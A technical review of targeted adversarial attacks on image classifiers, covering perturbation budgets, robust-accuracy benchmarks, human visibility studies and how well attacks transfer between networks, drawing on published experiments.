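The choice of target can change the required budget as much as the choice of network. The nearest wrong class is defined as the one that needs the smallest budget. In the four-pixel example, that class is u, which needs 0.025, while t needs 0.083. An attacker who picked one of the two at random would need 0.054 on average. With 1,000 classes, a randomly chosen target has a 1 in 999 chance of being the nearest.

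The least likely class is usually far away, but it isn't always the hardest to reach. The budget depends on the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and the class probabilities reflect only the gap. Suppose a fourth class starts 0.6 behind y, twice as far as t, but its absolute weights sum to 15. It could overtake y at a budget of 0.04, whereas t needs 0.06.

Measurements from different papers are hard to compare because the target class isn't the only thing that varies. At 16/255, Engstrom's attack reached a random class on 98.6% of images, and the attack by Cornelius and colleagues reached the least likely class on 64.3%. But the second attack took only 20 steps and faced the SHIELD defence, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the target. Kannan and colleagues used both kinds of target, but their white-box figures are the worst case over all the attacks and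 don't show the effect of each target. In a transfer test, they found that an iterative attack with random targets did the most damage, reducing the accuracy of an ensemble-trained network from 66.6% to 47.1%. That result counts errors of any kind, and random classes may be easier to move towards.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about near targets in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They aimed attacks at each of the nine wrong classes that a network ranked most likely, but counted any error as a success. An automatic procedure then divided 12,000 queries per image (forward or backward passes through the network) among the attacks according to how much each improved the result. Under L2, it assigned 4,700 queries to the targeted runs. Under L∞, it assigned them only 100 and gave most of the rest to random restarts. Near targets therefore added little under L∞, at least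 to a collection that already contained several strong attacks.

Researchers also disagree about which targets make a fair test. Kannan and colleagues reported only targeted results on ImageNet, following advice that an untargeted attack may just swap two similar breeds of dog. Engstrom and colleagues replied that targeted attacks are easier to defend against. Both points are right, because reaching a random class is harder than causing any error. An attack that can do it is stronger, but a defence that withstands only random targets is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks.

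### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench is the main public record of how well models withstand attacks at the standard budgets, and it labels its CIFAR-10 ranking "untargeted attack". The table shows the best models in the lists that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. The newest entries in those lists date from 2024, and the full ranking contains a few more models.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Ordinary model under attack |
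|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | not listed |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 0.00% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. The best 2020 model in these tables reaches 65.87%, and the leader, from 2024, is less than eight points better. Ordinary models have no measurable robustness at any of the listed budgets.

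If the model misclassifies 26.29% of the CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a targeted attack with the same budget can't succeed on a larger share unless it breaks images that AutoAttack missed. That 26.29% includes the 6.32% of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. The share that reaches one particular class is probably much lower, but neither RobustBench nor Scionis and colleagues measure it.

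*VanillaBench* (2026), another benchmark, reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64% on ImageNet at 4/255 and 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its best result is higher than RobustBench's on ImageNet but well below it on CIFAR-10. A different selection of models could explain the lower CIFAR-10 figure. If RobustBench's list is nearly complete, though, it could not explain the higher ImageNet figure, which needs checking before anyone treats it as a record.

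Rankings also shift with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack over a range of budgets on 30 defended models. On ImageNet under L∞, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking, and on CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 of the 20 moved at least five. Changing the norm can have an even larger effect. One CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks kept 66.5% accuracy at 8/255 but only 9.1% under an L1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of all pixel changes.

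### Finding the smallest sufficient budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends a binary search over the budget ε for each image, which takes fewer runs than testing every budget. The attacker runs PGD at a middle value of ε, then tries a smaller one if the attack succeeded and a larger one if it failed.

Suppose PGD reaches the target at 16/255 and the attacker wants the smallest whole number of levels that works.

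| Run | Budget tried | Result | Smallest budget now lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | fails | 9–16 |
| 2 | 12/255 | succeeds | 9–12 |
| 3 | 10/255 | succeeds | 9–10 |
| 4 | 9/255 | fails | 10 |

This takes five runs, including the first at 16/255, instead of the 16 needed to try every level. With 20 steps per run, that means computing 100 gradients instead of 320.

The search also gives the success rate at every budget, which can be plotted as a curve. If five images have smallest successful budgets of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 20 levels, the success rate is 40% at 4/255, 60% at 8/255 and 80% at 16/255. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) draws its robustness curves this way. The 2019 guide advises extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image, since a curve that levels off below 100% suggests a faulty attack.

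Binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, because a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, but PGD can succeed at 10/255 and fail at 12/255. The attacker should therefore keep the successful image with the smallest perturbation and measure that perturbation, which may be smaller than the run's budget. A failed run doesn't prove that the budget was too small, so the result is only an upper limit on the minimum budget.

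The step size should also scale with the budget, since a step that suits 16/255 is too coarse for 1/255. In their appendix, Dong, Fu and colleagues set it to 0.15ε and use 20 steps at each value of ε in white-box attacks. Together, those steps can cover one and a half times the width of the allowed interval. For FGSM, they ran a line search over budgets before the binary search, a sensible precaution because the attack can overshoot.

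*Minimum-norm* attacks look for the smallest perturbation directly. PGD fixes the budget and lowers the loss as far as it can, while a minimum-norm attack fixes the goal, an image in class t, and reduces the size of the change. The L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner does this in its targeted form by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second applies the margin loss until the target has the highest logit. The attack still uses a binary search, but over the constant c, which balances the two terms, rather than over ε.

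Scionis and colleagues turned Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack by letting its budget change during the run. For L∞, the starting budget follows the same reasoning as the linear bound, with the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss in place of the weights. The attack then shrinks the budget towards the size of the best perturbation so far after each success and expands it after each failure. One run therefore estimates the smallest successful budget without repeating the attack at a series of fixed values.

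Whether minimum-norm or fixed-budget attacks work better depends on the norm. With 12,000 queries per image, Scionis's collection of minimum-norm attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models at the standard L2 budget, lowering measured accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. At the standard L∞ budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. A fixed-budget attack is therefore at least as good, on average, when the only question is whether an L∞ budget of 8/255 is enough.

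A minimum-norm attack stops just inside the target class, where rounding to whole pixel levels can undo it. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the image enters the class and can use the rest of its budget to widen the gap between the target logit and the others. This can also help the image fool a different model.

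## When does the perturbation become visible?

No single budget separates visible perturbations from invisible ones. The budget limits the change to each pixel value, but visibility also depends on how many pixels change, where they are in the picture and how large the picture appears. At 8/255, viewers spotted about a quarter of the altered images in one recent test and more than four fifths in another.

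### From a budget to decibels

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared change in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean of δᵢ²)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If no pixel value moves by more than ε, the mean squared change cannot exceed ε², so the PSNR is at least −20 log₁₀ ε. Only a perturbation that moves every value by the full ε reaches this minimum. Noise drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε] has a mean square of ε²/3, so its PSNR is 4.8 decibels above the minimum.

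| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | PSNR of uniform random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 40.9 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 34.8 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 28.8 dB |

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured an average PSNR of 30.4 decibels for FGSM at 8/255 over six sets of images, which is close to the minimum. PGD averaged 32.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6 levels out of the 8 allowed, although its sign steps push many pixels to the edge of the budget.

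At 16/255, PGD stayed further from the limit. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.1 decibels on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, which corresponds to a typical change of 10 levels out of the 16 allowed. That is closer to the ratio for random noise than to the minimum possible under this budget. Some of PGD's steps probably cancelled out as gradients changed sign. Momentum makes successive steps agree more often, and I-FGSM with momentum reached 24.9 decibels, within a decibel of the minimum.

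### Why flat areas show more

People notice a change more easily in a clear sky than in a patch of grass, but PSNR weights both equally. Grass already varies from pixel to pixel, which hides a little extra variation, an effect vision scientists call masking. In a smooth sky, the perturbation is the only texture.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of masking. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, and identical images score 1. If the perturbation is unrelated to the picture and leaves the average brightness alone, the score for one window is approximately

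SSIM ≈ (2σ² + c) / (2σ² + s² + c)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original pixel values in the window, s is that of the perturbation and c is a constant, about 58.5 on the 0–255 scale. Take s = 6, roughly what PGD produced at 8/255. In a flat area with σ = 2, the score is 0.65. In a textured area with σ = 40, it is 0.99. The PSNR is the same in both.

A single budget for the whole picture therefore allows too much change in some places and needlessly little in others. *VIP* (2025), a study of attacks on models that answer questions about images, found that its attack gave better image quality with no fixed budget than with an L∞ budget of 0.2. It attributed this to texture and suggested that different regions need different budgets. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues noticed that their attack exploited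 dark regions, where a small change in pixel value can look larger.

Display size also affects how visible the perturbation is. Enlarging a 32-by-32 picture turns each altered pixel into a visible block. Shrinking a photograph to half its width and height averages the pixels in groups of four. If the changes to those pixels are independent, this halves the noise and raises the PSNR by 6 decibels, as much as halving the budget would. Shrinking reduces smoother perturbations less because neighbouring pixels change together.

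JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the perturbation, but at low quality it adds blocks and smears that can make even a clean picture look altered.

### Can viewers spot an altered image?

Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these viewer studies, with 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students at three institutions. They tested 20 attacks, ten of which were evasion attacks like PGD and ten of which planted a hidden trigger in a model. Evasion attacks that needed a budget had 8/255. Each questionnaire had 20 images or pairs of images, in one of three designs:

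- An original beside its altered version, with the question of whether they looked identical (504 responses).
- Single images to judge, after three clean examples from the same dataset (512 responses).
- Single images to judge, with no examples (510 responses).

For the evasion attacks that add noise, the average detection rate was 62.0% side by side and 49.4% with clean examples. These averages include attacks that use much less than the full budget, such as the minimum-norm Carlini–Wagner attack, which had a side-by-side rate of only 23.3%. The other attacks therefore averaged above 62.0% side by side.

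Detection rates should be read alongside false alarm rates. Students flagged 5.2% of the clean images when viewing images side by side, 12.5% with examples and 23.7% without examples. Those without examples also caught more of the altered images overall than those with examples. On ImageNet, false alarms stayed below 5.5% in all three designs. Noise was harder to spot on ImageNet images than on synthetic digits with plain backgrounds, as masking predicts.

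Participants were more sensitive in a test of bird photographs that Redgrave and Czajka (2025) report in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Each of the 330 people recruited online saw 50 images of 224 by 224 pixels: ten photographs, each in a clean version and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They did poorly at the smallest budgets but recognised most altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples of clean and altered images beforehand and could compare versions of the same photograph, so someone who glances at one picture without expecting an attack would probably notice less.

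A budget of 1/255 is often enough to fool an ordinary classifier, so visibility limits the attack mainly when the model is defended or when the image has to fool a model other than the one it was made on.

Two other recent tests found lower visibility. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) altered photographs of faces to stop image generators from imitating them. At 4/255, viewers asked to pick out the altered image did no better than chance. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten groups of viewers judged 25 clean and 25 altered images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The attack in the second paper, M-Attack-V2, targets models that handle both images and text, and its perturbations may look quite different from PGD's.

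Chance-level results need careful interpretation, because inattentive viewers produce them too. When Liu and colleagues tried their side-by-side test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, workers answered "different" about half the time both for identical pairs and for completely different ones, so the researchers had to discard the approach. Any study that reports chance performance therefore needs control questions with obvious answers.

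### What "imperceptible" usually means

In many attack papers, "imperceptible" means only that the perturbation fits a conventional budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used similar language early in the field's history, describing the ImageNet examples from Szegedy's group as "indistinguishable to the human eye". *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 attack papers, 27 of which measured the perturbation with a pixel norm such as L2 or L∞. Of those 27, about a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

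Other papers rely on the researchers' own judgement of what is visible. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked models that read marks on ballots, called perturbations of up to 8/255 imperceptible and those from 16/255 noticeable, based on its printed examples. Redgrave and Czajka's viewers spotted most bird photographs altered at 8/255, though the description may be fair for ballot marks. *RAID* (2025), which presents a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, measured the distortion at 8, 16 and 32/255 and declined to call any of it imperceptible.

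A test with viewers supports only the specific claim it tested. People may not notice that a picture has been altered when they see it alone, but spot the difference immediately when the original is beside it. They may also see the noise clearly and still name the object correctly. Elsayed and colleagues argue that the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require the change to be invisible, since an image made to change a person's judgement must change what that person perceives.

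### Small changes that sway human judgement

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether targeted perturbations could influence people as well as networks. They made images to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation budget was 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

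People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on clean ones. Noise alone could explain that, so the researchers also turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but stops it from matching the picture. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) republished the experiment and reported an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the adversarial images than for this control.

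Another condition tested whether the perturbation made people more likely to choose its target class. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog", so both answers were wrong. They chose the target class more often than chance in all three groups of images (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes). This condition used a slightly larger budget of 40.

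Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and cut the budget to 2, 4, 8 or 16. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different wrong class. They might be asked, for example, which version of an omelette looked more like a cat. The same pair also appeared with a question about the other class, so a general preference for the cleaner image could not explain the results. At every budget, people chose the version perturbed towards the class in the question more often than the other version, and this preference was stronger at larger budgets.

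The effect on people was real but tiny. At a budget of 2, they chose the version that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in making the images did so on 85.3%. If both people and the network guessed whenever the perturbation had no effect, it determined about 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's. People also made relatively few mistakes when naming single images, even at a budget of 16. So these perturbations can influence a forced choice between near-identical pictures without making the object shown look like something else.

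Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and highly variable, and that it fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. Much of the remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues partly address this concern by asking opposite questions about the same pair of images, but both groups' results suggest that people respond to these images very differently from networks.

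### Do other measures track the eye better?

The main alternatives to pixel norms are SSIM and learned perceptual distances. LPIPS, the best-known learned distance, passes the original and perturbed images through a trained network and compares their features, so a lower value means a closer match. Liu and colleagues used rank correlation to check how closely 24 measures followed their detection rates. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect match. The correlations for PSNR and SSIM are negative because higher values of these measures mean a smaller change.

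| Measure | Side by side, all attacks | With clean examples, all attacks | With clean examples, noise attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.80 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

L∞ is almost useless for predicting which noise attack is easier to spot, partly because most of these attacks had the same budget. Attacks also share a budget when papers compare them at a fixed ε. PSNR, the simplest alternative, predicted visibility about as well as LPIPS on these attacks.

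Each of these measures is unreliable outside the kind of image it suits. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy. Slightly shifting and rotating a picture of a horse gave an SSIM of 0.36, although it was plainly the same horse. Viewer tests from 2019 led to different advice. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* recommended replacing norms with image-quality measures, while *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* warned against defining a "small change" by pixel norms, SSIM or network features.

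An attacker can also optimise an image to score well on a quality measure, so a good score may show only that the attack exploited the measure's weaknesses. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) therefore reports nine quality measures instead of one.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. At 8/255, the average SSIM was 0.96 for PGD in Liu's tests, 0.85 in RAID and 0.79 for a conventional attack in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025). The papers used different images and attacks, and flat backgrounds alone can lower SSIM considerably. The trend is clearer within one dataset. In RAID, LPIPS rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

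### Same budget, different visibility

Zhao and colleagues compared PGD with 23 attacks designed for transfer, all with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Their measurements show how much perturbations can differ within the same limit.

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 dB | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| I-FGSM with random resizing (DI) | 28.0 dB | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 24.9 dB | 0.576 | 0.290 |
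| Attack on an adversarially trained surrogate (RFA) | 24.5 dB | 0.751 | 0.226 |
| Perturbations from a trained generator (CDA) | 24.2 dB | 0.605 | 0.337 |

PGD was less perceptible than the transfer attacks on almost every measure, though random resizing made the changes only slightly more perceptible. One score isn't enough to judge perceptibility, since RFA had the highest SSIM, because its changes follow the shapes in the picture, but one of the lowest PSNRs. Zhao's group used no human viewers, so we can't tell from the table whether RFA's images look better or worse than PGD's. The group's journal version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), extends the evaluation from nine defences to 11 and adds Google's commercial image-recognition service.

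*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compared the visibility of four attacks at 16/255 by showing ten people 40 images each, ten from each attack. Each person had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of the two versions of M-Attack. The order indicates which attacks were more visible, but the percentages aren't detection rates. Every image was adversarial and every viewer had to select half, so the four rates had to average 50% however visible the noise was.

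A perturbation can also exceed the L∞ budget and be less visible as a result. Elastic-net attacks limit a mixture of the L1 and L2 sizes, which favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to all of them. Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen reported in 2017 that such attacks fooled Mądry's MNIST network with little visible distortion, although some pixels changed by more than the budget of 0.3. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) limited SSIM directly. On adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, its attack succeeded at least about as often as the elastic-net attack and produced better-looking images.

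Attackers who stay with L∞ can still reduce the noise by stopping once the target class leads by a comfortable margin, or by averaging repeated runs, as Yang and colleagues did.

### When people see a different class too

Researchers who measure robust accuracy assume that an image's correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. Sharif and colleagues tested this assumption with human participants. In their L∞ study, 99 people each named the object in 25 CIFAR-10 images, which were either clean or altered by one of two versions of PGD with a limit of 0.1. One version raised the SSIM after each step to keep the image looking natural, and the other lowered it.

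| Images | Participants | Correct labels | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 36 | 91% | 4.45 |
| PGD, SSIM raised | 31 | 79% | 3.98 |
| PGD, SSIM lowered | 32 | 36% | 3.04 |

Both kinds of altered image stayed within the same limit, so the limit alone couldn't guarantee that people would still see the original object. The result was similar at an L2 distance of 6, where people correctly labelled 89% of the more natural images and 57% of the others. The three studies, including one that limited the number of changed pixels, had 399 participants in total.

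But these limits are far above the usual ones. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The second PGD version was also designed to mislead people, unlike an ordinary attack.

There is some evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 model leads the RobustBench list described earlier, ran a small human evaluation on AutoAttack images that had fooled the model. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. Elsayed and colleagues show one larger photograph, of a cat that looks more like a dog even at a budget of 8. They chose that cat because it already resembled a dog, and Veerabadran's participants rarely misnamed single images at 16, so such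 changes are probably much rarer at higher resolution.

If an altered picture looks like a dog to people, a network that still outputs "cat" counts as robust even though it disagrees with them. Training it to do so could teach it to ignore features that people rely on. A score of 100% at that budget is then the wrong goal. A better test would drop or relabel the images that people no longer recognise before calculating robust accuracy. Such images would not explain all of the errors today's models make, since the best CIFAR-10 result in the RobustBench list is 73.71%, well below the estimated human level of about 90%.

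## How often do targeted PGD images fool a different model, compared with other attacks?

Targeted images made with plain PGD on a single surrogate almost never make a different ImageNet model output the chosen class. Causing any error at all is much easier. In one recent benchmark, untargeted I-FGSM fooled ordinary victim models between 7.5% and 36.5% of the time, and one-step FGSM had a higher success rate on every one. Most comparisons between attacks count errors of any kind, so they don't show which attack is best at making another model output a particular class.

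### Why an image can fail on another model

PGD follows the surrogate's gradient, but the victim has a different gradient. Suppose that every slope has the same size m on the victim, and that the two gradients agree in sign on a share q of the n pixel values. A sign step of size ε along the surrogate's gradient then lowers the victim's loss by about

ε · m · n · (2q − 1)

The step works as well on the victim as a white-box step if the signs always agree, and has no effect if they agree half the time. With 150,528 pixel values and 52% agreement, it has 4% of the white-box effect, which is about 15 times the typical effect of random shifts. That may be enough to overturn a narrow lead for the correct class, but not a wide one.

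Agreement between the models probably falls as an attack goes on, because each later gradient depends on how the surrogate's loss curves around the altered image. Tramèr and colleagues compared one-step and iterative perturbations on the same ordinary Inception v3 and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.13, or an angle of about 83°. Most of the iterative perturbation was therefore absent from the first gradient, and some of it may be specific to that network.

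*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) offers a geometric explanation. An untargeted attack moves the image to a peak in the surrogate's loss, and the victim's loss surface may have a similar peak in a slightly different place. The image still has a high loss on the victim if the peak is broad, but not if it is narrow. Gubri and colleagues consider this explanation most plausible when the two networks have the same or a similar design.

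Making the victim predict a chosen class is harder still. Suppose the victim gives a photograph logits of 12 for the correct class, 10 for a similar class and 2 for the target. A perturbation made on the surrogate transfers only partly. It lowers the correct class's logit by 3, raises the target's by 3 and leaves the similar class's unchanged, so the logits are now 9, 10 and 5. The victim now misclassifies the photograph as the similar class, but the target's logit is still 5 below the highest. A white-box attack could go on to lower the similar class's logit, but an attacker without the victim's gradients can't tell that this is needed.

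### Untargeted transfer in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, then tested them on other networks. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the iterative attacks started from the original image and took ten steps of 1.6/255. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

| Network | FGSM | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum |
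|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.0 | 39.7 | 40.6 |

I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on almost every image but had the lowest success rate of the three attacks on every other network. It averaged 19.6% over the seven ordinary victims, compared with 28.5% for FGSM and 34.3% for the momentum version. FGSM images even fooled VGG-16 more often than the ResNet-50 they were made on.

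The benchmark's averages, 27.7% for I-FGSM and 30.3% for FGSM, make I-FGSM look better than this because they count the surrogate as one of 13 networks. Excluding the surrogate lowers the averages to 21.7% and 28.7%, which widens the gap from under three points to seven.

Transfer also depended heavily on the victim. The last four ordinary victims are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and all three attacks did worse on them than on the convolutional networks above them. The adversarially trained network had nearly the same error rate under every attack. It probably misclassifies many of these photographs even without an attack, so its 40% error rate is weak evidence of transfer.

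### Overfitting or unused budget?

Wang and colleagues conclude that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate and that momentum reduces this overfitting. The winners of a 2017 attack competition gave the same reason for using momentum. But the three attacks also differ in how much of the budget they use, which could explain part of the result.

FGSM moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by the full 16 levels, except where clipping limits the change. Ten I-FGSM steps of 1.6 levels add up to exactly 16, so a pixel value reaches its limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If one step goes the opposite way, the total change is 12.8. Momentum reduces this shortfall. Zhao and colleagues, also using a limit of 16/255, measured a typical change of about 10 levels for PGD and 14.5 for I-FGSM with momentum.

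Larger changes seem to transfer better, even when the L∞ budget stays fixed. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial images on commercial image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack, using 200 photographs for each of two tasks. Transfer correlated much more closely with the perturbation's L2 size than with its L∞ size, and images whose perturbations had a large L∞ size but a small L2 size could transfer poorly. One-step attacks also beat iterative ones on these services, whereas in Wang's benchmark FGSM beat plain I-FGSM but not the momentum version.

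An experiment by Gubri and colleagues supports the same explanation. They made adversarial images on a ResNet-50, using 50 steps of a tenth of the budget each, and tested them on eight other models. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, momentum improved untargeted transfer to all eight, raising success on a separately trained ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 53.0%. With an L2 budget of 3, momentum made transfer worse on all eight, and success on the same ResNet-50 fell from 53.9% to 48.7%. Under L2, the attack has enough steps to reach the full budget with or without momentum, so there is little unused budget for momentum to use.

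This doesn't rule out overfitting, since L2 and L∞ attacks also distribute their changes differently. A cleaner test would give FGSM, I-FGSM and the momentum version the same L∞ budget and perturbations of the same L2 size. Until someone runs that test, the benchmark's ranking is good evidence about which of these attacks to use for untargeted transfer, but weaker evidence about why some transfer better than others.

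### When the victim must output the chosen class

The 2017 competition that Google Brain ran for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives the most direct evidence about plain targeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), written with the leading teams, describes the results. Attackers submitted programs without being able to see or query the defences. The organisers ran each program on 5,000 unpublished images, with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16/255.

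The team that came third in the targeted track first tested ten-step attacks on 1,000 images, using one network to create each attack and then trying the results on other networks. The attacks generally made the original network predict the target class, even if that network was adversarially trained. They lowered accuracy on the other networks, but almost no images were classified as the target. The winning team saw no targeted transfer, and the runner-up concluded that its targeted images did not transfer well.

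The winning scores were nevertheless 0.78 for untargeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted ones, which means that the defences output the chosen class 40% of the time. The targeted score was higher than those reports would suggest because the winners aimed at several publicly available networks that they expected defenders to use, and many defenders did use them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, most of the top final submissions built on a network that their group had released. Much of the 40% was therefore probably close to white-box success, against known networks with a filter or some random resizing added. For every targeted attack in the competition, at least one defence never output the chosen class.

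Methods used to make untargeted attacks transfer don't always suit targeted ones. The runner-up's untargeted program applied small random changes of perspective while computing gradients. When the team tried this in its targeted attack, success fell severely even on the surrogates, because the images often ended up in a wrong class other than the target, so the team left the changes out of its targeted submission.

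Wang's benchmark has no targeted result for plain I-FGSM on one surrogate. The closest result is for an ensemble attack, which uses the gradients of four convolutional networks together and should transfer better than an attack on one of them. The table shows how often the ensemble attack succeeded on four transformers it had not used.

| Victim | Untargeted attack, any error | Targeted attack, chosen class |
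|---|---|---|
| ViT | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| PiT | 52.6% | 0.6% |
| Visformer | 67.5% | 0.9% |
| Swin | 65.3% | 0.9% |

The targeted attack took 300 steps and the untargeted one took ten, so the two columns differ in step count as well as goal. Three of the four surrogates classified the targeted images made on them as the chosen class at least 98.9% of the time, and VGG-16 did so 40.4% of the time.

Wang and colleagues define success as any misclassification, but their targeted figures must count only images assigned to the chosen class, because their adversarially trained network misclassifies about 40% of images under every basic untargeted attack, while the targeted success rate against it is 0.0% for this ensemble. Attacks designed for targeted transfer do far better in the same benchmark, so the near-zero rates are a limitation of the basic method, not of targeted transfer in general.

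### Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared PGD's iterative form, I-FGSM, with attacks that look for small perturbations. The study tested images made on each of 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), against all the others, for a total of 306 ordered pairs. In the untargeted tests, FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, the elastic-net attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

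The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks normally stop when the image is just inside the wrong class, so a slight difference between networks can undo them. An attacker can ask for a safer lead, κ, by using the loss

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

which keeps falling until the target leads every other logit by κ. Larger values of κ helped elastic-net images to transfer, but they remained far behind I-FGSM. They also made the attack fail more often on the surrogate. A fixed κ means different things on different networks, because some networks produce a much wider range of logits than others. On the commercial services, Mao and colleagues found that the gap between the two highest probabilities was a better guide to transfer than the gap between logits.

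The comparison was also uneven. Su and colleagues ran I-FGSM with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or about 26 to 77 levels out of 255, while the other two attacks were designed to keep their changes small. The largest budget is nearly five times the usual 16/255, and changes of that size are plainly visible in a photograph. The ranking therefore doesn't show that I-FGSM would also rank first with perturbations of equal size.

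I-FGSM images transferred better with a larger budget and with fewer steps. Fewer steps may again have helped by using more of the budget. Su and colleagues set each step to ε/T, so the steps always added up to ε, and a longer run had more chances to reverse direction and leave some of the budget unused.

FGSM's lead and the advice to take fewer steps apply only to untargeted attacks. When Su and colleagues gave FGSM a random target class, it reached that class on fewer than 3% of images, even on the surrogate network used to make them, and a larger budget lowered that rate. Ten steps of I-FGSM achieved high targeted success on all 18 networks. A targeted attack needs enough steps to reach the target class on the surrogate before it can transfer.

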